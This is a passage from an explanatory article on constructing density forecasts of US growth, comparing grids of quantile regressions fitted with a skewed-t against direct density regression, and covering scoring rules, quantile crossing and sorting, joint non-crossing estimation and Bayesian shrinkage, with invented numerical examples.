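# Building a full density forecast: grids of quantile regressions or direct density regression

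## What a density forecast is and two ways to build one

A density forecast gives the whole probability distribution of a future value. A prediction that US output will grow by 2 percent next year is a point forecast, a single number. A density forecast assigns a probability to every range of growth rates, such as below zero or between 1 and 3 percent. Central banks use density forecasts to describe the risks around their main projections. The New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* provides new density forecasts each month for US growth, unemployment and inflation. *Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, by Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues, presents a similar toolkit that European central bank staff built for euro area growth and inflation.

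Much of this work forecasts US GDP growth one quarter or one year ahead, which Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone made the standard application in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019). They used two predictors, current GDP growth and the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), a weighted average of 105 measures of financial activity. Positive values of the index mean that conditions are tighter than average. Their data start in 1973, when the index begins. They report in a 2018 post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also titled *Vulnerable Growth*, that growth and the NFCI are largely uncorrelated in normal times but have a strong negative relationship in downturns. When conditions tighten, the bad outcomes for the coming year get much worse while the good ones hardly change. A forecast of average growth alone would miss most of this change.

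### Distribution function, density and quantiles

Y denotes future growth, and x denotes the current values of the predictors. The conditional distribution is the distribution of Y given x, and three functions describe it equally well.

The distribution function F(y | x) is the probability that Y turns out no higher than y. The density f(y | x) is the slope of the distribution function, so the area under the density between two growth rates is the probability that growth lands between them. The quantile function Q(τ | x) takes a probability level τ between 0 and 1 and gives the smallest value q for which F(q | x) is at least τ. In November 2019, for example, the New York Fed put the 10 percent quantile of average growth over the next four quarters at −0.1 percent, which means it estimated a 10 percent chance of growth at or below that rate.

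Each function yields the others:

F(y) = ∫ f(z) dz, taken over all z up to y

F(y) = ∫ 1{Q(τ) ≤ y} dτ, taken over all τ from 0 to 1

f(Q(τ)) = 1 / Q′(τ)

In the second line, 1{…} equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, so the integral is the share of levels whose quantile is at or below y. The third line matters most in what follows. By that line, the density is high where neighbouring quantiles are close together and low where they are far apart. If the 25 percent quantile is 1.00 and the 30 percent quantile is 1.25, the average density between them is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. For a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, F(0) is 0.16, f(0) is 0.12 and Q(0.05) is −1.29.

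Skewness is the asymmetry of a density, usually measured as the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation. It is negative when the long tail is on the low side. A mode is a peak of the density, and a multimodal density has more than one.

An invented example shows what a user loses without the full distribution. Next year the economy falls into recession with probability 0.2, in which case growth is normal with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Otherwise the economy expands, and growth is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The resulting density has two peaks, a mean of 2 and a 5 percent quantile of −2.67. A single normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.84 has the same mean and 5 percent quantile, so reporting only those two numbers does not distinguish the two densities. Yet the probability of growth between −1 and 1 percent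 is 5 percent under the two-peaked density and 22 percent under the single normal. The expected shortfall, here the average outcome within the worst 5 percent, is −3.3 under the two-peaked density and −3.9 under the single normal. Users care about different features of the outlook, and Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, say a density is attractive because each user can extract whatever their own losses depend on.

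### A quantile grid or a single model

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone build the density in two steps, which the staff-report version of their paper (2016) describes in detail. They first estimate a separate quantile regression for each of the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95, predicting that quantile as a straight-line function of the predictors. These four regressions are the quantile grid. Four quantiles per quarter do not make a full density, so in the second step they fit a skewed-t, a parametric family with one peak and four parameters for location, scale, asymmetry and tail thickness. They choose the parameters that bring its quantiles as close as possible to the four estimates, and the fitted curve is the forecast for that quarter. The procedure is quick to compute, and the New York Fed still uses it every month, with levels 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90 and a different index of financial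 conditions.

Density regression uses a single model to estimate the whole conditional density. The forecaster writes down a formula for f(y | x) with unknown parameters and picks the values that best fit all the observed outcomes. As a check on its main results, the same staff report uses a simple version in which growth is normally distributed, with a mean and log variance that are each linear in the predictors. More flexible versions take a weighted sum of several normal densities, each with its own regression line, and let the weights vary with x. Schröder (2024), in *Mixing it up*, uses a mixture of this kind, with at most five components, to forecast US inflation. Because every quantile comes from the same density, a lower quantile can never lie above a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that this kind of fitting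 estimates the distribution for all quantiles and all predictor values simultaneously, which classical quantile regression does not do.

### Measuring how good a density forecast is

A density forecast is harder to grade than a point forecast, since the forecaster sees only one outcome and never the true distribution. Forecasters mostly use four measures. In the formulas, f and F are the forecast density and distribution function, and y is the outcome that occurred.

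The probability integral transform, PIT = F(y), is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. Over many forecasts from a well-calibrated model, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5 percent fall below 0.05 and half fall below 0.5.

The log score is log f(y), the log of the forecast density f at the outcome y. Higher is better. Some authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel, put a minus sign in front, so lower is better.

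The continuous ranked probability score is a squared distance between distribution functions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast. A lower score is better, and the score is in the same units as the outcome, here percentage points of growth.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the forecast density f with the true density g:

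KL = ∫ g(z) log( g(z) / f(z) ) dz

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a forecast density f from the true density g is the average log score a forecaster loses by using f instead of g. It is zero only when the two are the same. Computing it requires knowing g, so it is used mainly in simulations, where the researcher has chosen the true density.

Suppose there are two normal forecasts for a year in which growth turns out to be −1 percent. Forecast A has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Forecast B has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Adrian and colleagues associate this pattern of lower mean and higher volatility with tight financial conditions.

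| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| PIT | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Log score | −2.74 | −2.07 |
| CRPS | 1.99 | 0.83 |

For forecast A, the average distance between a draw and the outcome is 3.12, half the average distance between two draws is 1.13, and the difference, 1.99, is the CRPS. A point forecast of 2 percent would have scored 3, its absolute error. Forecast B does better on both scores, and its density at the outcome is almost twice as high as A's. But one year is little evidence of which forecast is better, and if growth had been 2.5 percent, A would have had the better log score. If B were the true distribution, the KL divergence of A would be 0.72, so a user of A would lose 0.72 in log score per forecast in the long run.

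The log score and the CRPS are both proper, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel caution that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, so which of two imperfect methods ranks higher can depend on the score.

### The charge against the grid

Schröder objects to the two-step procedure partly because the regressions are "estimated independently". The target distribution, the family fitted to the estimated quantiles, may also not match the true one, for instance when the true distribution has several peaks. Schröder concludes that the approach is open to approximation error. Schröder (2025), a later version of the same paper, makes the milder objection that the procedure risks over-smoothing, which can hide extra peaks, and treats quantile and density regression as complementary.

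Judging the charge requires separating estimation error from approximation error. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as data accumulate. Approximation error remains even with unlimited data, because the method's form cannot match the true distribution. In the two-peaked economy described earlier, the best-fitting normal distribution matches the mean and the variance, but its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.32, however long the sample. When the normal family is the right one, estimating its two parameters from 100 observations gives an average KL divergence of only about 0.01, by the usual large-sample approximation.

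By this standard, Schröder's criticism that the target distribution is mismatched is stronger than the criticism that the regressions are estimated separately. If the true quantiles are linear in the predictors, each regression converges to its own true line as the sample grows, so estimating them separately does no lasting harm. In a short sample, neighbouring lines can still drift apart or cross. Chahad and colleagues list crossing and unstable coefficients at extreme levels among the main weaknesses of the approach, but both are mostly estimation error when the true quantiles are linear. The mismatch of the target distribution is approximation error in the strict sense, and it is one of four sources of such error in a quantile grid.

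The regressions make every quantile a linear function of x. The relationship between growth and the NFCI, which is flat in normal times and steep in downturns, may well be curved, and a straight line would then be wrong at some values of the NFCI however large the sample. Adrian and colleagues also tried an estimator that doesn't assume linearity and found the same broad pattern, a moving left tail and a stable right one. This is only loosely reassuring, because they had to smooth that estimator heavily to keep it from overfitting, and the smoothing could easily have hidden a curve.

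Four quantiles leave much of a density's shape undetermined. In the two-peaked economy, the quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 are −2.67, 1.47, 3.49 and 4.53. A left-skewed density with a single peak can pass through all four points exactly, so even perfect estimates of these quantiles would not reveal the recession peak. Adding levels 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 gives quantiles of −2.00, −1.33 and 0.25. The gap between neighbouring quantiles then jumps from 0.67 to 1.58, which reveals the trough between the peaks, because widely spaced quantiles mean low density. Mitchell and colleagues point out that, in general, a longer sample brings the forecast distribution to the truth only at the chosen levels, and closing the gaps between them takes more levels. The extra regressions add estimation error, especially near the ends, where few observations bear on each one.

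The skewed-t distribution can be skewed in either direction and have thin or fat tails, but it has only one peak. The New York Fed's *Technical Background* (2023), which documents the bank's monthly forecasts, acknowledges that the skewed-t family cannot capture multimodality. Adding more quantile levels does not fix this, because the second step still fits a one-peaked distribution to the estimated quantiles.

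The grid has no regression below its lowest level, so the shape of the lower tail, the worst 5 percent of outcomes, comes from an assumption. The data can do little to correct it, because the sample of Adrian and colleagues covers 172 quarters, from 1973 to 2015, and only eight or nine of them fall below a 5 percent line. The two steps of the procedure also conflict. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) prove in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* that if the quantiles are straight lines all the way into the tail and the distribution is a skewed-t, tail thickness cannot depend on the predictors. Yet the fitting step estimates a new tail thickness every quarter.

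Density regression also has approximation error. A skewed-t estimated directly still has only one peak, and a normal density whose mean and variance move with the NFCI is symmetric in every quarter. A mixture with enough components can approximate almost any shape, but each component adds more coefficients to estimate from the same 172 quarters.

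## Estimating quantile regressions on a grid of levels

Each regression in a quantile grid is a linear model for a single quantile:

Q(τ | x) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x₁ + β₂(τ)x₂

In the growth model that Adrian and colleagues made standard, x₁ is current GDP growth and x₂ is the NFCI. The intercept and both slopes depend on the level τ. If the slopes were the same at every level, a change in the predictors would shift the whole distribution without changing its shape. Adrian and colleagues found that the lower tail moves while the upper tail is stable, which corresponds to an NFCI slope that is steeply negative at level 0.05 and near zero at 0.95.

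### The check loss

Least squares finds a line for the mean by minimising squared residuals. Quantile regression replaces the square with the check loss, which some authors call the tick loss. For a residual u, the outcome minus the fitted value, it is

ρτ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0})

Quantile regression at level τ minimizes a loss that weights each point of distance from the line by τ for outcomes above it and by 1 − τ for outcomes below it. At level 0.05, a point of distance below the line adds 0.95 to the loss, 19 times the 0.05 added by a point above it, so the fitted line sits low, with few outcomes beneath it.

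To see why the share beneath it is 5 percent, take a model with no predictors, in which the forecaster chooses a single number q. Now raise q by a small amount d. A share F(q) of the outcomes lies below q, and each of these costs (1 − τ)d more than before. The other outcomes each cost τd less. The average loss changes by

(1 − τ)F(q)d − τ(1 − F(q))d = (F(q) − τ)d

Raising q lowers the loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ, so the loss is smallest where F(q) = τ, and that q is the τ-quantile.

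Suppose the sample is five growth rates, −3, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the level is 0.25. The total loss is 4.75 at q = 0, 4.50 at q = 1 and 5.25 at q = 2, so the estimate is 1. If the worst outcome had been −10 instead of −3, all three losses would be higher but the minimum would still be at 1. Moving an outcome farther from the estimate on the same side doesn't change the estimate. One disastrous quarter therefore affects a quantile regression less than a least squares regression, though an extreme predictor value can still tilt the line.

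With predictors in the model, the line that minimizes the loss has a share τ of outcomes below it, apart from the few observations that lie exactly on it. Whether an outcome falls below the line is also uncorrelated with each predictor. These properties don't guarantee that the share is τ at every value of the predictors, which holds only if the true quantile is linear in them.

Forecasters also use this loss to grade quantile forecasts and call it the quantile score. The CRPS is twice its average over all levels.

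### How precisely a sample determines a quantile

The precision of a quantile estimate depends on the density at that quantile. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2006, derive the joint large-sample distribution of the estimates at all levels. For a model with only an intercept, fitted to T independent observations, their result reduces to

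standard error of Q(τ) = √(τ(1 − τ)/T) / f(Q(τ))

The numerator is the sampling error in the share of outcomes below the quantile. With 170 observations, the share below the true median is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.038. Dividing by the density converts this error in probability into an error in growth. The error in q is larger where the density is low, because q has to move further to cover the same share of outcomes.

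The table applies the formula to 170 quarters and two invented distributions of growth. One is normal with standard deviation 3. The other is an equal mixture of two normals with means −0.35 and 4.35, each with standard deviation 1, so its median is 2, where the density is low between the two peaks.

| Distribution | Level | Density at the quantile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.49 |
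| Normal | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.31 |
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.29 |
| Two peaks | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.17 |
| Two peaks | 0.50 | 0.025 | 1.5 |

In the two-peaked economy, the standard error is 0.17 for the quantile at the centre of the lower peak and 1.5 for the median, which lies in the valley. The formula somewhat overstates the error in the valley because it treats the density as constant around the quantile, when it rises on both sides. Allowing for this, an error of one standard deviation in the share moves the median by about 0.9 points, still three times the error under the normal distribution. A macroeconomic sample therefore gives the least precise estimates of the quantiles needed to locate a valley between two peaks.

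Fitted quantiles are less precise when predictors are far from their means. With a single predictor, if the density at the quantile is the same at every value of the predictor, the standard error of the fitted quantile is √(1 + z²) times its value at the mean, where z is the predictor's distance from its mean in standard deviations. At z = 3, as in a severe financial crisis, the factor is 3.2, and the standard error of 0.49 for the 5 percent quantile becomes about 1.5. The forecast is therefore least precise when central banks most want it. The true standard errors are probably larger still, because the formula assumes independent observations, and neighbouring quarterly observations of growth over the next four quarters have three quarters in common.

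At extreme levels the large-sample formula becomes unreliable. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, cite a rule of thumb that ordinary quantile regression is trustworthy only if τT/k is above 15 to 20, where k is the number of coefficients. For the 5 percent quantile of US growth, with 40 years of quarterly data and three coefficients, they get about 2.7. With 170 observations, even the lower threshold of 15 requires a level between about 0.26 and 0.74, so all four levels used by Adrian and colleagues fall outside the safe range, although 0.25 and 0.75 are only just outside it. Surprenant (2025), in *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting*, applies the same rule to 400 monthly observations and four coefficients and finds a safe range from 0.15 to 0.85, but still estimates 100 levels, acknowledging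 that some may be poorly estimated.

The rule may be stricter than forecasting requires. Carriero and colleagues tried a correction designed for extreme quantiles. It changed some coefficients, but the forecasts were very similar to those from ordinary quantile regression at levels down to 0.05.

### Separate regressions, correlated estimates

Schröder's objection that the regressions are "estimated independently" is correct about the computation. Each regression minimises its own loss. Minimising the sum of the losses at all levels would give the same lines, because no coefficient appears at more than one level.

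The estimates are not statistically independent, though, because every regression uses the same outcomes. If a sample contains unusually many recessions, the estimates at levels 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 will all be too low. For an intercept-only model, the covariance that Angrist and colleagues derive implies that the estimates at two levels τ < τ′ have correlation

√( τ(1 − τ′) / (τ′(1 − τ)) )

This is 0.40 for levels 0.05 and 0.25, only 0.05 for levels 0.05 and 0.95, and 0.90 for levels 0.50 and 0.55.

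The correlation matters because the density between two levels depends on the gap between their quantiles. Under the normal distribution in the table, the true gap between levels 0.50 and 0.55 is 0.38. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.41, and the estimated quantiles would be in the wrong order in almost one sample in five. The actual correlation reduces the standard error to 0.13. In an intercept-only model, the estimated quantiles cannot be in the wrong order because both come from the same sorted list of outcomes.

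Still, 0.13 is a third of the gap, so the implied density has an error of about one third. Only 8 or 9 of the 170 observations lie between the two quantiles, and no method can estimate the density precisely from so few without assuming something about its shape nearby. This limits how much a forecaster can learn by adding levels.

### What a straight line estimates when the true quantile is curved

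With unlimited data, least squares finds the straight line closest to the true mean in squared distance, even if the mean is curved. Angrist and colleagues prove a similar result for quantiles. The line that minimises the check loss also minimises

E[ w(x) × (line at x − Q(τ | x))² ]

The weight w(x) is an average of the outcome's density between the line and the true quantile, with more emphasis on points near the true quantile. When the line is close to the true quantile, the weight is about half the density there.

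The expectation also weights each value of x by how often it occurs. The line therefore fits best where predictor values are common and outcomes cluster tightly around the quantile. Severe financial stress gets little weight because it is rare and goes with volatile growth.

An invented economy illustrates the size of the error. A stress index is 0 in 60 percent of quarters, 1 in 30 percent and 2 in 10 percent. Growth is normally distributed at each index value, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 at index 0, mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2 at index 1, and mean 0 and standard deviation 3 at index 2. As the index rises, the true 5 percent quantile of growth falls slowly at first and then steeply. The table compares this quantile with the line that quantile regression would find with unlimited data.

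| Index | True 5% quantile | Fitted line | Actual chance of growth below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.12 | 5.9% |
| 1 | −0.79 | −1.94 | 1.3% |
| 2 | −4.93 | −3.76 | 10.5% |

Over all quarters, growth falls below the line exactly 5 percent of the time, so a check of average coverage would not reveal a problem. But because of approximation error, the chance of falling below the line is twice what the forecast implies in severe stress and about a quarter of what it implies in mild stress.

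Real forecasts show some signs of misspecification. If a 5 percent quantile forecast is right in every period, the timing of outcomes below it should be unpredictable. Surprenant forecast 112 monthly US series, each paired with the NFCI in a system of linear quantile regressions, and found that outcomes below the 5 percent forecast and above the 95 percent forecast tended to cluster in time. Clustering became less frequent when Surprenant added common factors drawn from all the series, so missing predictors, as well as curvature, may explain part of it.

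Misspecification also changes the standard errors, because the term τ(1 − τ) in the formula holds only when the line is correct. Angrist and colleagues give a covariance that remains valid when the line is wrong. In their US wage data, the adjustment mattered more for statements about many levels at once, such as a density forecast, than for statements about a single level.

### The Bayesian version

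A Bayesian forecaster needs a likelihood, meaning a probability distribution for the outcomes given the coefficients, and quantile regression does not supply one. The usual choice is the asymmetric Laplace distribution. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, write its density for a residual ε as

τ(1 − τ)/σ × exp( −ρτ(ε/σ) )

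where σ is a scale parameter. The check loss is in the exponent, so the coefficients that maximise this likelihood are the ones that minimise the check loss. The quantile of this distribution at level τ is zero, which puts the regression line at the right quantile.

*Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) treats this distribution only as a working likelihood, used to get good estimates of the quantile. It can't be the true distribution of growth at every level, because its single peak is at the 5 percent quantile of growth for level 0.05 and at the 95 percent quantile for level 0.95. *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression* (2018) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the true coefficients at the usual √T rate, although the likelihood is wrong.

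The asymmetric Laplace is popular partly because it is easy to compute with. It is equivalent to a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on a hidden exponential variable v:

Y = x′β + κ₁v + √(σκ₂v) × z, with κ₁ = (1 − 2τ)/(τ(1 − τ)) and κ₂ = 2/(τ(1 − τ))

Here z is standard normal and x′β is the regression line. Given v, this is an ordinary regression with normal errors. The computer draws the hidden variables, the scale and the coefficients in turn, and after many rounds the draws come from the posterior. Carriero and colleagues take 6,000 draws for each level and discard the first 1,000.

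The width of the posterior is less reliable than its centre. For an intercept-only model in a large sample, the posterior variance is about σ/(Tf), where f is the density at the quantile, while the true sampling variance is τ(1 − τ)/(Tf²). The two agree only if σ equals τ(1 − τ)/f, but researchers often fix σ at an arbitrary constant. With σ = 1 and 170 observations, the posterior standard deviation of the median is 0.21 where the density is 0.133, while the correct value is 0.29. In the valley, where the density is 0.025, it is 0.49, while the correct value is 1.5. *Valid standard errors* proposes a correction based on the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how the estimates change when the weight of each observation changes slightly.

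An arbitrary scale would not matter for the density forecasts of Carriero and colleagues, who use only the posterior mean of the coefficients. It would affect the width of the forecast in the Bayesian version that Mitchell and colleagues use, which pools simulated outcomes across all the posterior draws to include uncertainty about the coefficients.

### What shrinkage gains

The main practical advantage of the Bayesian version is the prior, which lets the forecaster shrink imprecise coefficients toward zero. This shrinkage adds some bias but reduces sampling error. Frequentist estimation can also shrink coefficients with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the check loss.

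Carriero and colleagues compared several kinds of shrinkage on US data, with forecasts from 1985 to 2019 at horizons of one, four and twelve quarters. One was the Minnesota prior, a standard choice in macroeconomic forecasting, which pulls the coefficients on other variables toward zero more strongly than the coefficient on the variable's own past. The coefficient on the past value has a prior variance of 0.04, so a coefficient of 0.4 would be two prior standard deviations from zero. Another was the horseshoe prior, which pulls small coefficients almost to zero and leaves large ones nearly untouched. They also tried partial quantile regression, a frequentist method that compresses many predictors into one factor, chosen separately at each level to predict that quantile.

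The gains depended on the number of predictors. In the model with only past growth and the NFCI, the methods differed little in the tails, and the ridge penalty improved the middle quantiles by 6 to 9 percent. With a larger set of predictors, partial quantile regression improved the quantile score by up to 24 percent at one quarter ahead and 22 percent at four, relative to ordinary quantile regression on the small set. With 29 predictors, the best gains were 26 and 30 percent. For unemployment, the gain in the upper tail reached 40 percent at four quarters. But some partial quantile regression forecasts were very volatile at long horizons, and the paper notes that the scores may not reflect this.

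*Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2025) finds that Bayesian quantile regression dominates the frequentist kind, whereas its 2022 working paper version ranked partial quantile regression first. Both versions find that shrinkage helps. *An improved model to forecast tail risk to macro indicators* (Marcellino, 2025) adds that the gains from shrinkage are large and consistent when there are more than a few predictors, and that tests typically reject the optimality of simple frequentist quantile forecasts but not of Bayesian ones.

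Shrinkage is therefore unlikely to repair the 5 percent quantile in the two-predictor growth model. It mostly helps by making a larger set of predictors usable, which matters if the misspecification comes from missing predictors.

### Crossing

Quantile lines that are estimated separately can cross. If the estimated 5 percent line is −2 − 2x and the 25 percent line is −x, where x is an index of financial conditions, then the 5 percent line lies above the 25 percent line whenever x is below −2.

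| x | 5% line | 25% line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 4 | 3 |

In tight conditions the lines are far apart and in the right order. At x = −2 they meet, and in looser conditions the 5 percent quantile lies above the 25 percent quantile. At x = −3 the implied average density between the two levels is 0.20/(3 − 4) = −0.2, which is impossible.

Two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so, as Surprenant points out, a linear model whose slopes differ across levels can be exactly right only if the predictors stay within bounds. If x never falls below −2, the crossing in the example does no harm. Fitted quantile regressions are always in the right order at the average values of the predictors, so crossing is a problem when the predictors take unusual values.

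Crossing can come from estimation error or from the model, and the remedy depends on which it is. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007; journal version 2010) distinguishes the two cases by what would happen with unlimited data. If the lines would be in the right order over the range of the predictors, the crossing is estimation error. If they would still cross, the linear form is wrong. The paper recommends avoiding the second case by adding transformations of the predictors, such as squares, until the problem goes away. In a sample of 170 quarters, each added term also makes the estimates less precise, so the advice is easier to follow with large datasets.

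### Sorting the quantiles

The simplest repair is to sort the fitted values. At x = −3, the values 4 and 3 become 3 and 4, so the lower level gets the smaller value. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this rearrangement and define it for the whole quantile curve. The fitted quantile at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is a random variable with a proper distribution, and the quantiles of that distribution form the rearranged curve. On a fine, evenly spaced grid, this amounts to sorting the fitted values.

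They prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original, whether distance is measured by the average absolute error over all levels, the average squared error or any similar measure. For squared error, sorting strictly reduces the error whenever the estimated curve falls over some range of levels and the true curve rises throughout. The result holds for any sample size and any estimation method, even when the model is wrong.

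Suppose the true quantiles at x = −3 are 2.5 and 3.5. The original estimates, 4 and 3, have errors of 1.5 and 0.5, while the sorted estimates have errors of 0.5 and 0.5, so sorting reduces the total absolute error from 2 to 1. The guarantee covers only the total error, so sorting can make the estimate of a single quantile worse. If the true quantiles were 3.9 and 4.2, sorting would lower the total error from 1.3 to 1.1 but raise the error at the 5 percent level from 0.1 to 0.9.

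The other main result is that if the lines would be in the right order with unlimited data, the sorted estimates have the same large-sample distribution as the originals, so the usual standard errors and bootstrap remain valid. If the lines would still cross, the sorted and original curves converge to different limits. Chernozhukov and colleagues use this difference to test the model. They construct a confidence region around the original curve for all levels at once and reject the model if the sorted curve leaves the region at any point. They describe the test as conservative but easy to compute.

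Sorting can also create a misleading density. Suppose the true quantiles at levels 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 are 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25, which implies a density of 0.2. If the estimates are 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, sorting gives 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which implies a density of 0.5. Crossed estimates are usually close together, so a narrow peak where the raw estimates crossed may be an artifact.

Sorting is nevertheless the standard fix for quantile crossing in macroeconomic work. Mitchell and colleagues sort before they build their densities, and Chahad and colleagues recommend sorting for the euro area. Fitting a skewed-t distribution also hides crossing, but the result is not guaranteed to be closer to the truth.

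Quantile curves can still cross when each level has its own Bayesian regression. Rodrigues and Fan (2017), in *Regression Adjustment for Noncrossing Bayesian Quantile Regression*, correct the crossing in a second stage that, unlike plain sorting, also uses information from neighbouring levels.

### Estimating the levels jointly

Sorting changes the fitted quantiles but not the coefficients. Bondell, Reich and Wang (2010), in *Noncrossing quantile regression curve estimation*, instead estimate all levels together by minimising the total check loss subject to the constraint that no line falls below the one for the next lower level.

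Imposing this at every observation would take 516 constraints with 172 quarters and four levels. Far fewer are enough, because the difference between two lines is itself a line, so its lowest value over a given range is at one of the ends. With several predictors, the lowest value is at a corner of the box formed by their ranges. A single constraint at that corner for each pair of neighbouring levels, three in this example, therefore rules out crossing everywhere in the box.

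In the example above, the 25 percent line minus the 5 percent line is 2 + x. If x ranges from −3 to 3, this difference falls to −1 at x = −3, which breaks the constraint. One way to satisfy it is to keep the intercepts and reduce the difference in slopes from 1 to 2/3, for example by changing the 5 percent line from −2 − 2x to −2 − 1.67x. The lines then just touch at x = −3, but the 5 percent quantile at x = 3 rises from −8 to −7. A constraint that matters only in loose conditions has made the forecast for tight conditions less severe. The actual estimator would choose the adjustment that raises the loss least, and it may also move the intercepts, but a side effect of this kind is hard to avoid because each line has only one slope.

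Under standard conditions, the constrained estimator has the same large-sample distribution as separate regressions, and it gives the same lines if the separate lines do not cross. Joint estimation can therefore help only in small samples.

Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer (2024), in *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, show that the constraint shrinks the differences between slopes at neighbouring levels, as the example suggests. They add a parameter α that sets the size of the box in which the lines may not cross. At α = 0 the box is a single point, the average of the predictors, where separately estimated lines never cross, so the result is separate quantile regression. At α = 1 the box covers the observed range, which gives the estimator of Bondell and colleagues. As α grows without limit, the lines may not cross anywhere, so they must be parallel, and the result is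 composite quantile regression, in which every level has the same slopes. Szendrei and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data.

They tested the estimators on simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 observations. The table gives the errors in the 10 percent quantile for a design with four predictors whose slopes vary only slightly across levels.

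| Observations | Separate regressions | Non-crossing (α = 1) | α chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 46.5 |
| 100 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| 200 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 23.9 |

The non-crossing constraint reduces the error by 9 percent with 50 observations and by about 1 percent with 200, as the large-sample theory predicts. On this evidence, ruling out crossing would improve the quantiles only slightly with US quarterly data since 1973. The benefit is larger for the euro area, where samples are shorter.

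Choosing α gives a much bigger gain, 22 to 23 percent at the smallest and largest sample sizes, but this design favours it because the true slopes are nearly the same at every level. In a harder design, where some predictors matter only in the tails, the plain non-crossing estimator was best and the tuned version was nearly as good. All these comparisons use ordinary quantile regression without sorting as the baseline, so they do not show how much of the gain from joint estimation a forecaster could get by sorting alone.

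Szendrei and colleagues also applied the method to US growth, using the same two predictors as Adrian and colleagues. In what they describe as a small out-of-sample exercise, their tuned estimator gave the best forecasts in most cases.

Mitchell and colleagues had less success with a related idea, which did not improve their forecasts of US growth. They estimated quantile regressions at 99 levels, with one set of slopes for all levels at or below 0.05 and another for all levels at or above 0.95, so that the extreme quantiles could draw on more data.

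Joint estimation has not replaced separate regressions. Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) fit a separate regression at each of 19 quantile levels to combine several models' forecasts of US inflation.

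## Fitting one parametric distribution to the estimated quantiles

The quantile regressions, whether estimated separately or jointly, give a handful of points on the quantile function for each quarter. The second step fits a skewed-t distribution to these points. Azzalini and Capitanio proposed this family in 2003.

### The skewed-t density

The density has four parameters, μ, σ, α and ν:

f(y) = (2/σ) × t(z; ν) × T( αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1 ), with z = (y − μ)/σ

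Here t(z; ν) is the density of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, a symmetric bell curve with fatter tails than the normal. T is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom.

The factor T creates the asymmetry by weighting the bell curve by 2T, which lies between 0 and 2. When α is negative, the weight is above 1 for outcomes below μ and below 1 for outcomes above μ, which moves probability to the left. The weights at equal distances on either side of μ add up to 2, so the total probability stays at one.

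The location μ shifts the curve and the scale σ stretches it. The shape α sets the direction and strength of the asymmetry, and ν sets the thickness of the tails, with smaller values giving fatter tails. When α = 0, the density is an ordinary Student's t, and if ν is also infinite, it is a normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When α is not zero, μ is neither the mean nor the peak. For example, with μ = 2, σ = 3, α = −2 and infinite ν, the mean is −0.14 and the peak is at 0.41.

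Far from the centre, the skewed-t density falls in proportion to |z|^−(ν + 1). One tail can hold more probability than the other, but both thin out at the same rate. Because of this rate, the variance is finite only if ν is above 2, the skewness only if ν is above 3, and the kurtosis only if ν is above 4. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when the tails are fatter.

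### Matching four quantiles

For each quarter, the forecaster chooses the four parameters that minimise

Σ ( Q̂(τ) − Q(τ; μ, σ, α, ν) )², summed over τ = 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95

where Q̂(τ) is the estimated quantile and Q(τ; μ, σ, α, ν) is the quantile of the skewed-t. Location and scale absorb two of the four numbers. What remains is the width of the outer range relative to the inner one, which mainly determines ν, and the size of the lower gap relative to the upper one, which mainly determines α. For a normal distribution, the distance from the 5 to the 95 percent quantile is 2.44 times the distance from the 25 to the 75 percent quantile. For a Student's t with ν = 4 it is 2.88 times.

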